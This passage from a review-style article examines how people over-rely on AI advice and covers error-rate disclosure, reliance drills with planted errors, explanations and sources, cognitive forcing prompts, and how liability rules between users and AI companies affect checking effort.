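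Giving users more specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told users which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong, users in three domains caught more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. This suggests that they didn't simply reject more of its advice. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a language model's wording matched its actual confidence.

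Lijo's formula shows why such descriptions help even people who already know the overall error rate. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of briefs about large companies and 19% of briefs about small ones, and a user writes equal numbers of each. If errors take five minutes to find and the other costs are as before, a user who knows only the 10% average should check every brief for about 12 minutes. A user who knows both rates should check briefs about large companies for less than a minute and briefs about small ones for almost 16. Both users miss the same share of errors, but the second spends about four minutes less per brief on average. This supports the economic view that checking should follow the error rate for each kind of task.

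Blanchard and colleagues caution that none of the studies they reviewed varied the subject matter within a single experiment, for example by comparing medical answers with less risky ones. As a result, nobody knows whether people check more carefully where they have reason to expect errors.

### Critical thinking as a habit

Some people may check AI answers more than others out of habit. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item questionnaire that measures how much people verify AI answers, want to understand how AI works, and reflect on the wider effects of using it. The researchers tested it in six studies with 1,341 people in total.

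In the last study, 191 people judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them true. Some statements came with a link to relevant evidence, while others had a broken link, an irrelevant one or none. People who scored one point higher on the scale were about 7 percentage points more accurate. The scale explained 6% of the variation in accuracy and only 2% of the variation in how much people said they had checked.

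The link with accuracy was stronger for statements without a useful source. Lau and colleagues infer from this that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, but they may also have known more to begin with. The accuracy score combines accepting false statements, rejecting true ones and answering "unsure", so it doesn't show which mistakes high scorers avoided.

The study also didn't train anyone. People's scores were fairly stable over one or two weeks, which makes the questionnaire useful for comparing people or testing a course. We still don't know whether a course could raise the scores, or whether people would then make fewer mistakes.

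### Reliance drills

Employers often test their staff with fake phishing emails. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for AI advice. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly adds an error to the AI's output and checks whether the user rejects it.

The investigator first chooses an error that makes the advice worse than what the person would have produced alone, since otherwise following it might be sensible. The investigator can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one example, GPT-4o mini wrongly attributes a patient's heart sounds to aortic stenosis. The investigator then assesses the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work is realistic, but the investigator must be able to stop it before anyone is harmed. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would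 allow drills only in a separate training environment. Afterwards, the investigator repairs any damage and explains the exercise. Users who fail get a warning and, if they keep failing, a course.

Hunter and colleagues present this as a proposal, and there seems to be no published trial in a workplace. Laboratory experiments have used the same method to measure over-reliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted misinformation in AI answers while people ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the 77 participants' behaviour showed who relied on the AI most. Heavy reliers pasted whole paragraphs and did not read the task properly, and some accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. This shows that planted errors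 can detect over-reliance, but it does not show that drills reduce it.

A drill that contains only wrong answers can also reward people for distrusting every answer. Peh and colleagues avoid this by also scoring job candidates on whether they leave correct output alone. Hunter and colleagues recognise that users may over-correct, and they rely on the conversation after the drill to prevent it.

Drills would also be slow to identify careless individuals. Someone who misses 6 of 20 planted errors may have a true miss rate from about 15% to 50%. If the investigator plants an error in one draft in a hundred and the person handles five drafts a day, even this rough estimate takes 400 working days. An employer could get a reliable figure for a whole department much sooner.

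The view based on prey animals gives the best case for drills, because drills keep users somewhat wary when real errors are rare, but the extra checking takes time. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of drafts and drills plant errors in another 1%. Under the usual assumptions, a user who responds to the combined rate will check each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 0.8. Half as many real errors will escape, but the user will lose about one minute per draft overall. Drills are therefore more useful where errors are common and people have stopped looking for them.

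### Explanations and sources

An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes errors easier to find, as the drawn route did in the maze studies. The table uses Lijo's model to show how much this matters. It gives the average time lost to reading, checking, repairs and later problems when an AI errs on 10% of drafts and a user spends three minutes reading each draft's explanation.

| Explanation | Minutes lost per draft |
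|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Halves the time it takes to find an error | 14 |
| Doesn't make errors easier to find | 21 |
| Doesn't make errors easier to find, but makes the AI seem ten times more reliable | 55 |

The last row describes a real danger with language models, which can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made more wrong decisions after wrong AI suggestions than people who saw no suggestions. This happened whether the AI gave only a label or added written reasoning or highlighted text.

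Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with links to sources. Explanations alone led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources led them to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, because the contradiction revealed the error. Broken or irrelevant links presumably would not have helped. These results support the economic view's prediction that people will miss fewer errors when errors are quicker to find. They also support the view that discernment matters more than the general level of trust.

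Highlighting uncertain words is a less direct way to guide checking. Bo and colleagues shaded the words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. On the law questions, people accepted 38% of wrong advice, down from 56% without shading, but they also rejected 48% of right advice, up from 34%. The increase in rejected right advice wasn't statistically significant, but d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, rose only from about 0.3 to 0.4, so most of the effect was probably extra suspicion. One reason may be that a model can give a word a low probability only because a synonym would fit equally well, yet give a false date a high one. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, shading had the opposite effect.

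### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are steps in a task that make people think before they accept an answer. The simplest is to ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found that this can correct how often people follow the AI without making them any better at telling when it is right. Asking for the user's answer first is also impractical for long reports.

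Bo and colleagues also tested giving the reasoning without the conclusion, so that users have to work it out. In the counting figures, accepting the AI's advice means making any move towards its estimate.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions, full advice | 56% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Law questions, conclusion left out | 37% | 42% | 0.5 |
| Counting, full advice | 85% | 9% | 0.3 |
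| Counting, conclusion left out | 57% | 33% | 0.3 |

In the counting task, people had to do the last step of the calculation to learn the AI's estimate, and many apparently didn't bother. They used the advice much less, whether it was good or bad. Requiring extra effort can therefore discourage people from using advice without helping them judge it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that ask users to think about an AI's plan. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked to continue.

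None of the prompts significantly changed how many wrong drafts people accepted or how many sound ones they rejected, compared with clicking to continue. People who looked for assumptions did accept fewer wrong drafts than people who imagined a step failing. But when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the order of all four groups by accuracy reversed, and the assumptions group went from highest to lowest. The adjustment also made the tasks with errors look easier than the ones without, which suggests that right and wrong may have been swapped in the adjusted analysis. Until someone resolves this, the experiment gives little reason to choose any of the prompts.

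Other changes to the workflow require less of the person who receives the advice. One is to get a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the advice, and another is to let the AI decide alone when it is confident. Both have worked better in tests than paying people for accuracy, which made them only a little more careful.

### Who pays for errors

Organisations can't rely on a disclaimer to protect them when their AI is wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also penalised lawyers who filed citations invented by AI. These rulings make whoever passed on the advice bear the loss. Another possibility is to make the company that built the AI pay part of it.

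*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models this choice. In the model, a company sells an AI that predicts whether a patient has a disease. If the prediction is positive, the doctor puts effort into learning whether treatment would help the patient. Treating a healthy patient does harm, and the law makes the doctor pay a share α of that harm and the company pay the rest.

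The doctor should increase her effort until the burden of a little more equals

α × (error rate she believes in) × (chance that treatment has no benefit) × (harm)

If the user knows the AI's true error rate, the best rule is to make her pay for all the harm (α = 1). This gives her the full incentive to make the right amount of effort. It also gives the company the full incentive to make the AI as accurate as is worthwhile, because she will pay more for an AI that exposes her to less liability.

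If she thinks errors are rarer than they are, her effort will be too low. Reducing her liability lowers it further. Lijo's model gives a rough idea of how large these effects are, although it describes checking the AI's output rather than learning about the treatment. The table assumes an AI that errs on 10% of drafts and shows the time spent checking and the share of drafts with an error that checking missed.

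| | User knows the error rate is 10% | User thinks it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| User bears the whole loss | 12.3 minutes, 0.8% | 8.9 minutes, 1.7% |
| User bears half of it | 8.8 minutes, 1.7% | 5.3 minutes, 3.4% |

Sharing liability can still be better when users overestimate the AI, because it changes how much the company invests in accuracy. If users think each improvement in accuracy is bigger than it is, they will overpay for improvements, and the company will invest too much in them. A company that has to pay for part of the harm will choose a less accurate AI, which gives users more reason to make an effort. Total effort rises only if this outweighs the direct effect of reducing users' liability.

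If improvements look smaller than they are, the company will invest too little in accuracy. Making the company pay for part of the harm may then raise accuracy, but it could also lower accuracy further, because users put in less effort when the AI is more accurate, so each error does more harm and the company has to pay more for it. Holding AI companies liable therefore doesn't guarantee better AI or more careful users.

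Like the economic view, the model assumes that effort rises and falls with the expected loss. It also assumes that there is a single seller, that both sides can afford to pay, and that the doctor's effort never leads her to reject advice that would have helped. Because of this last assumption, the model can't show how liability affects the rejection of correct advice. In practice, a doctor who fears being sued may well reject more correct advice. When a company deliberately manipulates users, its liability acts as the penalty in the inspection game, where a heavier penalty lets users check less.

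Obidzinski and Oytana also consider a rule under which the company pays only if its AI is less accurate than a required minimum. A court would need to know what accuracy was achievable and how much the company had invested, which is hard to establish when even the developers don't fully understand how the system works. They add that a company without competitors has no reason to correct customers who overrate its product. Warnings and training may therefore have to come from somebody else, such as a public authority or a rival company.
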